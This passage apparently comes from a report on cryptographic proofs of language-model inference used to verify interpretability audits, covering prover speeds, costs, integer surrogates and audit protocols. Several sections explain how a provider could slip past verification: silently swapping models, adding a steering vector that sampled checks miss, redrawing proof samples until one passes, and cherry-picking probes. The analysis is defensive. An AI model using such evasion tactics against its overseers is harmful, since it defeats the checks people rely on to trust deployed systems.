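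Attestable's speeds are believable because it claims to be only 20 to 30% faster than Sable on a model of about the same size. Sable's speed is 41 tokens a second on one text of 16,384 tokens and 65 on four texts of 4,096 tokens each. Attestable's proof is more unusual, since it is at least 17 times smaller than the Sable proof in the table and takes less than a second to check. Proving the checker's own work inside a second proof could achieve this. But without the code, or even the name of the proof system, the figures are unverified claims by the vendor.

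### Why the newer systems are faster

All these provers start by giving up floating-point arithmetic, at least for the matrix products. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, found that simulating it inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. The whole-number replacement is less accurate, which a later section discusses. Yoon and colleagues also extended DeepProve to set the precision of weights, activations and lookup tables separately, and found that using fewer bits or smaller tables often saved less than expected. In ordinary computing, halving the number of bits roughly halves the memory a model needs. But a prover represents 4-bit and 8-bit numbers as field elements of the same size, so going from 8 bits to 4 may save very little.

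The choice of field matters more. zkLLM's numbers have about 255 bits, so multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit words, whereas Sable's 31-bit numbers fit into one word. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field, which leaves more room than Sable's before a sum exceeds the field's size.

The commitments also changed. zkLLM commits to data with elliptic curves, which give very short proofs but require the prover to do many slow multiplications. FlashProve and Sable instead use error-correcting codes and Merkle trees. Hashing is faster, but the proof must include many opened positions with their hashes. This is why a Sable proof is more than 600 times as large as zkLLM's, although it covers only twice as many tokens.

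The remaining gains come from engineering, and Solberg describes three techniques in detail.

- *One sumcheck for two jobs.* The prover has to show that each intermediate number obeys the arithmetic rules and that each lookup comes from the table. Sable checks both in a single sumcheck where it can, so the GPU passes over the data once instead of twice.
- *Recomputing instead of storing.* The intermediate numbers for a 16,384-token text would fill about 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Sable recomputes them when it needs them again and keeps the working data within a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory and at most 188 gigabytes in the host computer.
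- *Keeping the work on the GPU.* A proof draws about a million random challenges, and each one depends on a hash of what came before. Sending data to the main processor for every challenge would leave the GPU waiting, so Sable hashes on the GPU. It also records the GPU commands for one layer and replays them for the other layers, since the layers are almost identical.

Batching also reduces the work per token, because opening the weights takes nearly the same work however many tokens the prover handles at once. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for one text of 4,096 tokens and 253 seconds for four such texts, which is 2.7 times as long. FlashProve handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together. It also commits to all the weights beforehand, which takes 39 minutes and must be repeated after about 16 million requests.

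FlashProve's 400-billion-weight result is for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4% of its weights on any one token. Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes about as long per active weight and token as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B, and that both take roughly a fiftieth of zkLLM's time, though on newer GPUs. If all 400 billion weights acted on every token and the time per active weight stayed the same, FlashProve's speed would fall from 110 tokens a second to fewer than five.

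Mixture-of-experts models aren't automatically fast to prove. Sable took 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost as long as for Qwen2.5-32B, even though each token uses only a few of the experts in a layer. FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster than Sable per active weight on its mixture-of-experts model, Maverick, and it also hides the weights. FlashProve may be faster partly because Maverick uses many more weights per token, so the work that doesn't depend on the weights is a smaller share of the total.

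Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) relays a comparison from Anthropic's technical report, in which an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick. FlashProve does this in about nine seconds, though Anthropic chose the comparison and the two systems may have run on different hardware.

### How many times slower than running the model?

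Prover developers often report an *overhead*, the time to make a proof divided by the time to run the model on the same text. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50, as given earlier. Help Net Security gives about 72 for FlashProve, rising to 94 under the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

These ratios depend heavily on what the proof is compared with. Solberg compares Sable with a serving engine written for the same whole-number model. In another of Solberg's tests, that engine read a 4,096-token prompt and produced its first new token in 1.24 seconds, so a 92.5-second proof is about 75 times slower. SGLang, a popular program for running language models, did the same job with an 8-bit version of the model in 0.46 seconds, which makes the proof about 200 times slower. FlashProve's overhead is already relative to a fast baseline, the popular open-source program vLLM running Maverick on eight H100s.

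A model writes text more slowly than it reads it, because it produces one token at a time. Solberg's engine writes 428.5 tokens a second when working on 32 texts at once, and Sable proves about 44 a second, so proving is about 10 times slower than writing. An interpretability audit on fixed prompts only involves reading, so the larger ratios for reading apply.

*The Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that noze looked into, puts the overhead of proofs at around 1,000 times. This summary figure can be misleading, since the preprint's own example is a small network that takes 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove, a ratio of 75.

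### The bill for the worked audit

Sable's price is the easiest to use because Solberg gives it in dollars. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at the public GPU rental price of about $2.49 an hour. The audit's 2,048,000 tokens would need 500 such proofs, which would take 12.8 hours on one GPU and cost $32.

The table applies the published speeds of four systems to the same number of tokens.

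| Speed taken from | Time on one GPU | Proofs to download | Time to check them on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 5.2 hours | 38 GB | 12 hours |
| Attestable (unreplicated) | 7 to 11 hours | – | – |
| Sable | 12.8 hours | 71 GB | 2.6 hours |
| zkLLM | 9.3 days | Under 0.2 GB | – |

Each row describes a different model, so the table doesn't compare what four provers would charge for the same job. The public price of an H100 may also differ from that of Solberg's GPU. FlashProve's 5.2 hours would cost about $13 at the same $2.49 an hour, and about $26 at twice that price.

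The work of checking the proofs is harder to dismiss than the work of producing them. Any reader who wants to verify the finding has to download tens of gigabytes and leave a computer running for some hours. A larger machine can cut the 12 hours in FlashProve's row considerably. Checking one proof takes 21 seconds on a single thread and still takes 17 seconds on 24 threads, but checking 24 proofs in parallel should get through all 2,000 in about half an hour, if the computer has enough memory.

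The $32 estimate is probably too high for the worked example, because Sable's timings come from longer texts and the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. Proving 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds as one text and 253 seconds as four shorter texts, which have a quarter as many attention scores in total. If attention explains the whole 145-second difference, it took about 193 of the 398 seconds. Solberg also puts attention at about half. With 16 prompts of 1,024 tokens, attention would take about 12 seconds and the whole proof about 217. The audit needs 125 of these proofs, covering only 43 of the model's 64 layers. If the time falls in proportion to the layers, the total is about five hours, or $13.

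The sparse autoencoder adds little to this. For a ReLU dictionary, the main extra step is opening the encoder's commitment. With a method like Solberg's, the prover has to fold all 5.4 billion of the encoder's numbers unless the developer commits to each row separately, but that is only about a sixth of the number of model weights. For a top-k dictionary, ranking every feature takes a fifth more lookups, which would add an hour or so and a few dollars. The one-sided shortcut would avoid most of that. The developer commits to the dictionary only once, and at FlashProve's speed this would take about a minute for the encoder and decoder together.

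The larger claims from the earlier sections cost more to prove, but not prohibitively more. The test with 19 control directions takes 21 runs of the model for each text, counting the unchanged run and the one with direction v. For 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, Sable would need 5,250 proofs, which would take 5.6 days on one GPU and cost $336. Proving that no linear probe beats a stated score on 20,000 prompts requires about $320 of forward passes.

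The estimate leaves out several steps that could take a lot of computation, the most important of which is hiding the weights. FlashProve's speed includes this step but Sable's doesn't, and Solberg has not measured how much computation the extra masking would add. Solberg also plans to shrink the proofs by proving the checker's work inside a second proof. For a 4,096-token proof, this requires proving 4.2 million steps of a hash function at 2.8 millionths of a second each, or about 12 seconds. That excludes the time to commit to the second proof's data, which Solberg has not yet measured.

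The construction in an earlier section adds up the counts from 125 proofs using elliptic-curve commitments, which Liang and colleagues also use. Sable and FlashProve use hash-based commitments, which can't be added this way, so someone would have to build a bridge between the two or a second proof that verifies all the others. Linking each layer to the next through commitments to the activations is also untested at this scale. According to noze, Wang's end-to-end measurements stop at models with 128 numbers per activation, while the example has 5,120.

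The bill also excludes the salary of the programmer who writes the encoder, the maximum, the threshold and the count for one of these provers. For a first audit, that salary would be many times the cost of the GPU. It would be a smaller part of the cost of a second audit, because auditors could reuse the code for a linear probe or a ReLU feature in every later audit of the same kind of claim.

### One audit against every response

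Proving everything a service writes takes far more computing than the few hours needed per audit. If a provider answered 100 million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens in total, proving them all at FlashProve's speed would keep about 10,800 H100s busy around the clock. Reading the same tokens with vLLM would take only 115 to 150 H100s, judging by the overhead of 72 to 94 times.

The proofs would add up to about 1.9 million gigabytes a day. The provider would also have to make a new commitment to its weights about six times a day because of the 16-million limit, as a later section explains. With batches of 24 requests, each proof would arrive nearly four minutes after the batch started.

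Proving the audit of 2,000 prompts takes as much work as 2,000 of these requests, or 1/50,000 of what the service would have to prove each day.

Song's design for commercial services tries to reduce computation by proving only random parts of each response, but so far the prototype is also slow. Song reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. A much faster test took 1.49 seconds on a model of about 30 billion weights, but it treated the weights as public and covered only one part of the full claim.

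The running claim doesn't require proof of the service's responses, but the finding is interesting only if customers use the model that the developer audited. A regulator could ask the provider to prove a small share of its traffic, chosen at random after the answers have gone out. Proving one request in 10,000 would take about one H100 in the example above. If a provider swaps models for 1% of requests, a checker would need about 300 proved requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one swap, which is roughly 47 minutes of computing at FlashProve's speed. This works only if the provider cannot predict which requests the checker will choose, and if an honest provider can always produce the proof.

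### Larger and closed models

Developers of the largest closed models don't generally publish how many weights they have, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of an audit. If such a model used ten times as many weights per token as Maverick, and the time per active weight stayed the same, the audit would take about 52 hours on one H100. At $2.49 an hour, it would cost about $130. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, the cost would be $13,000, which is unlikely to determine whether a company that trains such models does the audit.

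Memory could be more of a problem. FlashProve needs one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a host computer with about 290 gigabytes, according to Help Net Security, or 260, according to Solberg. Maverick's weights alone take up about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A model with 2 trillion weights would take up 1,000 gigabytes at 4 bits and 2,000 at 8 bits. Large servers can hold that much, and a prover could also read the weights from disk, but no one has published a test at this size.

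GPU memory depends more on the length of the text. Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens uses 72 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes. Xia and colleagues ran into a similar memory limit with proofs of fine-tuning, where a model with 13 billion weights didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but fit on an 80-gigabyte one.

Auditors might also most want to check long texts, such as the transcript of an AI agent's full day of work. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and Sable's largest test has 16,384, while Google lists a window of 256,000 tokens for Gemma 4 31B. Going by the split between attention and other work above, one Sable proof at that length would take about 15 hours and cost $36, more than the audit of 2,000 short prompts, if the memory problem were solved. Solberg notes that in some newer models most layers attend only a limited distance back, which would remove most of these attention scores.

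Provers also have to fit the model's architecture. Infobae notes that FlashProve only accepts mixture-of-experts models. To extend Sable from Qwen2.5 to the Qwen3 models, Solberg had to add proofs for an extra normalisation step and for choosing experts, and then show again that no intermediate number could exceed the field's size. A small mistake can break the proof. In the step that scores the experts, Solberg lets the prover divide by at most 2¹⁴, because with a limit of 2¹⁵ the system would accept a forged score.

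A closed model may use operations that no public prover handles. Its developer would probably have to write the proofs for them in-house, since outsiders don't know the design, and would have to do this again whenever the architecture changed. The developer might also want to make the whole-number version of the model more accurate, which would increase proving time. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg estimates that using more bits in attention would recover about a third of the lost accuracy and increase proving time by 30 to 68%.

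Anthropic is well placed to try, since it has both a prover and closed models. Infobae reports that Anthropic says FlashProve could be used to prove that a safety analysis was done on a particular model. But the published tests used Meta's model, not Claude. According to Ticong, the code repository is labeled an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

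## Is the model in the proof the model that people use?

A proof covers only the weights behind one commitment. A developer could commit to a well-behaved model, prove the running claim about it for a few dollars of computing, and serve customers a different model. With an open model, anyone can rebuild the commitment from the downloaded weights and run the same file. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that with a closed model, the proof ties an output only to the committed weights, not to an outside reference model. They also show that a valid proof does not establish that the committed weights use the full architecture the developer declared.

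### What can differ between the audit and the service

The simplest mismatch occurs when a provider serves a different model under the same name. Wang lists silent swaps to a cheaper model and cached answers among the risks, and notes that only contracts deter them today. Song adds skipped layers, a shortened context and a smaller budget for hidden reasoning. All of these changes are hard to detect from outputs. According to Song, a statistical test that compares a service's answers with reference answers from the real model fails when the provider swaps the model for 20% of requests or fewer.

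Further training also breaks the link between the proof and the model people use, even when nobody intends to deceive. Changing one weight changes the commitment, so a reader can tell that the model changed but not by how much. Feature j may still track deception in the new model, or row j of the dictionary may now respond to something else. The amount of training is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changed, since the experiments mentioned earlier found that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety measures.

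Providers often place hidden instructions before the customer's text. These leave the weights unchanged but change the activations, because the activation at each token depends on the tokens before it. A feature that doesn't activate on any of 1,000 honest prompts might activate on some of them once the instructions are added. Solberg's verifier rejects any proof over a text with a prefix that the client hasn't seen. A company that wants to keep its instructions secret could commit to them along with the weights, as Song proposes. The audit could then put the same instructions in front of all 2,000 prompts and prove that they match the commitment.

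Quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits, changes both the weights and the activations. A provider might serve a 16-bit version to some customers and an 8-bit version to others. In Song's design, each number format needs its own commitment, so an audit of one wouldn't cover the other. Song's first version also doesn't cover text from other models, such as summaries of hidden reasoning, or the external classifiers that some providers place around a model.

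### The integer surrogate

Even an honest developer has a further problem, because the provers in the previous section don't prove the floating-point model's computation. Floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order can vary with the software and with how many requests the GPU handles at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations. A proof needs a single right answer, so provers replace the model with an integer surrogate, a version that uses only whole numbers.

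In Solberg's system, a published program makes the surrogate by rounding each of the original weights to 8 bits. It picks the scales by running the model on 1,024 tokens of technical text. Solberg compared the surrogate, Sable's version, with the 16-bit original and with simulations of two common 8-bit formats. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, here Wikipedia articles, so lower is better. The third column shows how often a version's top-ranked next token matches the original's. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

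| Model | Version | Perplexity above original | Same top token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8-bit integer | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sable | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sable | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
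| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

Sable loses far more accuracy on Qwen2.5-32B than the ordinary 8-bit formats do, so 8-bit storage alone doesn't explain the gap. A third of the gap comes from the 8-bit queries and keys, and extra bits in attention would recover it. The exam scores fall by less than two points, which many customers would accept.

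But a model's behavior can change even when its average score stays close to the original's. On the maths problems, the original Qwen3-32B opened 92 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while Sable's version did so 527 times, although the score moved by only 1.7 points. An auditor who studies the original's habits would want to know this.

Solberg reports that the top token of FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. The integer version starts from a 4-bit release of the weights, so these figures probably include the loss from that compression. They don't show that FlashProve's arithmetic is more accurate than Sable's. FlashProve has no results on exam questions or maths problems.

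Yoon and colleagues tested integer versions of nine language models and found that accuracy depends much more on the precision of the activations than on that of the weights. The lookup tables for functions such as softmax can cause most of the loss. In several large models, the main source was the table for the inverse square root in the normalisation step, and enlarging that table alone brought performance close to the original model's. A developer may therefore be able to fix a surrogate with a small change once it knows which step causes the loss.

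### Does a finding carry over to the surrogate?

Solberg compared outputs, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for probes or sparse-autoencoder features. Whether the two models produce the same tokens is weak evidence about whether their feature values agree, because a feature's value can cross the threshold τ without changing the next token, and a near tie between two tokens can flip while the feature's value barely changes.

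One difference is easy to correct. Solberg's program rotates the activations, multiplying them by a random orthogonal matrix so that a few very large values spread over many positions. The rotation leaves the floating-point model's behavior unchanged, but an encoder trained on the original activations no longer works on the rotated ones. For example, the toy feature's encoder row (2, 1) and the activation (3, 4) have a dot product of 10. A quarter turn changes the activation to (−4, 3), and its dot product with the old row is −5. Turning the row as well gives (−1, 2), and the dot product is 10 again. The developer has to apply the program's rotation to the real encoder row, which has 5,120 numbers, and then round the results to whole numbers.

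Rounding errors are harder to deal with. They build up over 43 layers, and the running claim uses the feature's highest value across 1,024 tokens, so an error at any one token can push the feature over the threshold. If this happened at one token in 100,000, the feature would fire on about another 1% of the honest prompts, a third of the reported 3%. A probe on averaged activations should be less affected, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

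The natural test is to run both versions on the same prompts. Yoon and colleagues define a surrogate's fidelity error as the average of d(M(x), Q(x)) over a set of inputs x, where M is the original, Q is the surrogate and d is any measure of disagreement. They suggest measuring disagreement in the numbers inside the model, the predicted next tokens, and task scores. For the running claim, d could be 1 when the feature fires in only one version and 0 otherwise. If the surrogate fires on 30 honest prompts and the two versions disagree on 12, the original fires on between 18 and 42.

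The developer could also build a safety margin into the proof. Suppose tests show that the feature's highest value on a prompt never differs by more than 0.2 between the original and the surrogate. The developer then proves that the surrogate's value exceeds τ + 0.2 on at least 920 deceptive prompts and τ − 0.2 on at most 30 honest ones. If the 0.2 limit holds on these prompts, the claim is also true of the original, and the proof takes no more work than before. This works for ReLU features but less well for a top-k dictionary, where a tiny error can swap the 50th and 51st features and set feature j to zero.

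The limit of 0.2 is a claim about the floating-point model, so the surrogate's proof can't establish it. Readers would have to trust a measurement by the developer or by an auditor with access to both versions, but they would be trusting one number instead of the whole experiment.

A provider could make the model in the proof the one people use by serving the surrogate to customers on Solberg's engine. The engine produces text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once, but takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. Customers would also get the slightly lower accuracy shown in the table.

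### Proving the floating-point run

FlashProve-Next, Song's single-author preprint from November 2026, takes the opposite approach and leaves the service's floating-point arithmetic in place. It works in three steps.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights in the format it actually uses, the hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens, and the rounding error it allows for each kind of operation. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
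2. While the model answers a request, the software records the numbers going into every matrix multiplication and attention step. The engine otherwise runs as usual.
3. After the reply, a random draw picks some of the recorded steps. For each one, the prover calculates the exact result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is close enough to it.

Each check starts from the engine's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors from earlier layers don't add up. But rounding within a single step can still be large compared with the answer. Suppose a step subtracts 99.9 from 100, and the engine stores numbers with a relative error of up to 1/256. Each number could be off by about 0.4, although the correct answer is only 0.1. Allowing an error of, say, 5% of the answer would reject honest work here. Song instead scales the allowance with the sizes of the numbers being added or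 subtracted.

Recording only each layer's final output doesn't work. In Song's test on Qwen3-0.6B, the allowed deviation for a whole layer was about 10⁸⁷ times the change the layer makes, so every possible output would have passed. Song therefore records seven to eight times as many numbers.

Song's limits on faulty computing work and on substituted tokens are both 0.5 by default, so a provider can pass with just under half of the work faulty and just under half of the tokens substituted. Song counts the work on the prompt and on the reply separately. If it counted them together, a provider could use a model that takes less computing for an entire 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt and still pass, since the reply is only about 5% of the work.

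Song chose the limits to catch shortcuts that save money. In a simulation of one such shortcut, 8-bit quantization, every quantized multiplication failed, and those multiplications made up 68% of the cost. With a limit of 0.1, proofs would cost about 6.6 times as much.

An interpretability auditor should also worry about a provider that does all the work but changes one thing. Suppose the provider adds a steering vector to the activations at layer 43 while serving customers, without changing the committed weights. Only the step with the added vector fails, because every later step is a correct calculation on altered inputs. Song's accounting would also count the next three steps as failed. In a model with 64 layers and two steps per layer, those four steps are about 3% of the work, far below the limit.

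The provider could still be caught, because a single bad sample invalidates a proof. With Song's 210 samples of the computing work, the chance that all of them miss a 3% fault is about one in 800. But a provider working alone can keep redrawing the samples, as with any Fiat–Shamir proof, and after some 800 tries it would probably draw a set that misses the fault. Song's second mode prevents this by having the provider fix its record at the end of the reply, before an outsider supplies the random seed. This mode uses 102 samples of the computing work, which would catch the steering vector about 96% of the time, so an auditor should insist on it.

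Song labels each claim as measured, proved, estimated or open. The measurements support the idea of allowances. All 392,928 steps that Song checked in honest runs of two small models fell within them, as did about 1.85 million more in five models, the largest with 30 billion weights. However, a default setting in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, put 2,268 of 3,024 honest rows outside the allowances, some by a factor of 31. A provider would have to change that setting or risk failing its own proofs. In Song's tests, matching the required arithmetic slowed the service by 1% to 3%.

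The complete proofs cover much smaller models. A proof for a 152-token text on Qwen3-0.6B, using all 315 samples, took 65 minutes on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as producing the text. The faster proof mentioned in the previous section used 153 samples and a better GPU. Song also ran the system on a model with 4 billion weights, but with only six samples, too few to catch much. The test on 30 billion weights mentioned earlier did not connect the recorded activations to the reply. Nobody has used this design to prove a full reply from a closed model of that size. Song's figures for contexts of at least 4,096 tokens, and for models with at least 70 billion weights, are estimates.

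### Linking the audit to the service

The running claim needs a full proof of the activations, as explained earlier. The link to the service can be looser, because it only has to show that customers use the audited weights. It would consist of a public register of commitments, proofs for a random sample of replies, and a new audit whenever the weights change.

Solberg's register holds the commitment to the weights and a fingerprint of every other constant in the calculation, such as the lookup tables. For a closed model, it would also need the commitment to the hidden prompts, the dates each version was in service, and the audit proofs for that version. Everyone must see the same entries, or a provider could show the auditor one commitment and its customers another.

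If the audit uses an integer surrogate, the register needs two commitments, one for the deployed weights and one for the surrogate's. The developer should also prove that the published conversion program turns the first set of weights into the second. Song's one-time proof similarly shows that the whole numbers used in later proofs match the deployed bits. Solberg's conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic, so a developer would probably have to rewrite it. Proving the conversion would show that the surrogate came from the deployed weights, but the two models could still behave differently.

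To allow the random sampling described in the previous section, the provider would commit to each reply as it sends it. The sample has to be small because, on Qwen3-0.6B, Song's prover takes about 103 times as long as the model takes to answer. Proving 1% of replies would therefore double the computing bill.

Sampling can fail honest providers if they serve the floating-point model but can prove only the surrogate. If the surrogate picked the same token at 86.3% of positions, independently each time, a 100-token reply would match in full about once in 2.5 million tries, and an honest provider would fail nearly every check. Agreement is probably higher on a model's own replies, which are more predictable than Wikipedia text. But even at 99% per token, only 37% of 100-token replies would match. Regulators can therefore require the provider to serve the surrogate, accept a looser test such as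 FlashProve's optional one for stored replies, or wait for a design like Song's to work on large models.

Repeating the audit after each weight change costs only $13 to $32 in computing for the worked example at Sable's speed. The dictionary is a bigger problem, because a sparse autoencoder trained on the old activations may describe the new ones badly. If the autoencoder is retrained, feature j may be a different feature. The developer would then have to find the matching feature and test its label again, which takes people's time. Providers that fine-tune models for individual customers would need a separate entry, and perhaps a separate audit, for each customer's model.

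Song's commitment covers the weights, the hidden prompts and the sampling key, so editing a prompt or replacing the key also produces a new identifier. By design, outsiders can't tell these routine updates from a change of weights. An auditor could ask for a new audit after every update, but proving that the new identifier still covers the old weights would take much less work. Song builds the identifier from separate commitments to the weights and the settings, so this proof should be fairly simple, although the preprint doesn't describe it.

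FlashProve needs to change its commitment often for a different reason. According to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch, the limit given in the previous section. Song explains that such limits exist because, with this family of commitments, each proof reveals a few more positions of the encoded weights. The same kind of leak would expose Sable's weights after about 19,000 proofs. Each new commitment would need a proof that it holds the same weights as the last. Song avoids the limit by checking the opened weights inside the proof, where the reader never sees them.

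## How can a valid proof support a misleading claim?

Suppose the cryptography holds and customers use the audited weights. A developer proves that feature j fires on at least 920 of 1,000 deceptive prompts and on at most 30 of 1,000 honest ones. Readers can be sure of both counts and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the counts depend on the question, prompts and feature the developer chose.

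### Correct counts, wrong conclusion

Suppose a reader uses feature j as an alarm for deceptive conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of a million conversations, the feature fires on 920 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 29,970 (3%) of the 999,000 honest ones, so only about 3% of the alarms are real. The proof is valid, but the reader would be wrong to conclude from it that an alarm is probably right.

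Averages can hide a failure too. If the 1,000 deceptive prompts cover five kinds of deception with 200 prompts each, the feature could fire on all 800 prompts of four kinds but on only 120 of the 200 prompts of the fifth. The total is still 920, even though the feature misses 40% of the prompts of one kind. A developer can avoid this by proving a separate count for each kind, which takes almost no extra work because the forward passes are the same.

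In the earlier loan example, the applicant may be so far from any point where the model's decision changes that LIME gets the same answer at every nearby input. Its formula then explains nothing, but the bank could still give it to the customer with a proof that it ran LIME correctly. BorderLIME, a variant by Yadav and colleagues, first looks for the closest point with a different answer and explains the decision there.

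### When the developer knows the test in advance

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a decision tree certified at over 99% accuracy on audit data known to its developer could score under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. Decision trees are much simpler than language models, and the gap was smaller for a neural network, which scored 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on held-out data. The paper also reviewed nine published schemes for certifying secret models. Three had this weakness, and three more would have it if the auditor used public test data.

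A valid proof in these schemes can support a misleading claim because soundness, as cryptographers usually define it, concerns one fixed list of inputs. The proof covers a test f, for example "the error rate on these n inputs is at most 5%". The auditor cares about a broader property F, such as an error rate of at most 5% on all inputs the model will receive from the same source, and a model can pass f without satisfying F.

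Luck and colleagues therefore propose a stronger definition. Under it, a scheme is secure if any developer who passes the audit has committed to a model that satisfies a slightly weaker version of F, except with a small probability that the auditor can calculate. F has to be weakened because a finite sample never matches its source exactly.

In the definition for accuracy, the developer claims an error rate of at most t, and the auditor accepts if the error rate on n fresh inputs is at most t + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that meets the claim fails with probability at most 2 × exp(−2nδ²), and a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ passes with at most the same probability. With 10,000 inputs and a δ of 2 percentage points, or 40,000 inputs and a δ of 1 point, both probabilities are below one in 1,000. The total chance of accepting a bad model is roughly this sampling error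 plus the much smaller error of the proof system.

As before, the calculation holds only if the inputs are independent of the model. Like Liang and colleagues, Luck and colleagues ensure this by having the developer commit before the auditor picks the inputs. Checking the training data afterwards is a poor substitute, because in their tests, standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the problem.

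### Commit, challenge, prove

The same order works for an interpretability claim, although the developer must commit to more. A protocol for the running claim could look like this.

1. The auditor describes the kinds of prompts the claim covers, collects a pool of them in private, and publishes a commitment to the pool.
2. The developer commits to the weights and the dictionary, and publishes the layer, the index j, the threshold τ, the firing rule and the two pass marks. It also declares how many features or probes it will test.
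3. The auditor draws 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest prompts at random from the pool and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves the two counts by a deadline. If no proof arrives, the auditor records a failure.
5. The auditor publishes the prompts with the result and never uses them again.

The developer has to fix the threshold τ before it sees the prompts, because otherwise it could choose whichever value makes the counts look best. The auditor's commitment to the prompt pool protects the developer, since the auditor could otherwise swap in unusually hard prompts after learning the claim. Luck and colleagues point to an earlier design by Kang and others in which the customer commits to the test data and both sides put down a deposit. A provider that fails to prove the promised accuracy, or refuses to try, loses its deposit.

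The random draw must also be out of the developer's control. If a hash of the developer's commitment picked the prompts, as in a Fiat–Shamir proof, the developer could change the salt in the commitment to get a different set each time. A feature that fires on 89% of deceptive prompts reaches 920 in about one draw in 1,000, so after 1,000 tries the developer would have a better than even chance of finding a set that passes. Each try takes only an ordinary run of the model. A random number that both sides contribute to, as in Yadav and colleagues' system, would stop this, but it wouldn't help with a small public pool, because the developer could prepare for every prompt in it.

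The auditor retires the prompts because the developer has now seen them. The next version of the model may train on them, perhaps by accident if the prompts end up in data collected from the web. Since every change of weights calls for a new audit, each update uses up another 2,000 prompts. Luck and colleagues suggest three ways to cope:

- The auditor can keep collecting fresh data.
- The auditor and the developer can use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The prompts would then stay secret and reusable, but it would probably add a lot of work to proofs that are already slow.
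- The auditor can test continuously on what customers send. Real conversations would show how often feature j fires in use, but someone would still have to decide which of them were deceptive.

The order of events can't prevent every kind of misleading claim. Luck and colleagues do not know how to certify properties that involve no test data, such as whether a model's training method protects the privacy of people in its training set.

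### How precise is 920 out of 1,000?

With 1,000 fresh, independent prompts, the standard error of a 92% rate is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or 0.86 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 90.3% to 93.7%. An exact binomial calculation gives nearly the same range, 90.1% to 93.6%.

The proof shows only that the count is *at least* 920, so readers get a lower limit on the true rate, which is 90.4% at 95% confidence. The corresponding upper limit for honest prompts, calculated earlier, is about 4%. Each limit has a one-in-20 chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as one in ten.

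Readers may want more certainty for a safety claim, with only a one-in-1,000 chance of error. Luck and colleagues' formula then gives a δ of 6.2 points for 1,000 prompts, which guarantees a firing rate of about 86%, while the exact calculation guarantees 89%. With the same 92% result on 10,000 deceptive prompts, the formula guarantees 90%, and on 40,000 it guarantees 91%. At the earlier prices, 10,000 prompts in each group would cost between $130 and $320 to prove. Writing 20,000 fresh prompts would probably cost much more.

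An honest developer also has to allow for bad luck in the sample. If feature j's true rate is exactly 92%, it reaches a pass mark of 920 only about half the time. Lowering the mark to 900 raises that to about 99%, but readers could then conclude only that the rate is above about 88%.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Auditors often produce large test sets by filling in templates, and a feature that fires on one version of a template tends to fire on the others. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 20 versions each of 50 templates, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The set then carries about as much information as 95 independent prompts, and the 95% interval widens to roughly 85% to 96%. The proof cannot show this loss of precision. The auditor should sample templates at random, or count each template once.

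### Picking the best of many candidates

A developer can train hundreds of probes or dictionaries and report the one that did best. Suppose it has many candidate probes that all have a true rate of 90%, so a claim of 92% would be false for any of them. Each has a 1.8% chance of scoring at least 920 on a given set of 1,000 prompts. The table shows how the chance of at least one passing by luck grows with the number of candidates if their results are independent. The last column gives the pass mark that keeps this chance at or below 5%.

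| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one reaches 920 | Corrected pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 916 |
| 10 | 16% | 925 |
| 100 | 83% | 931 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 936 |

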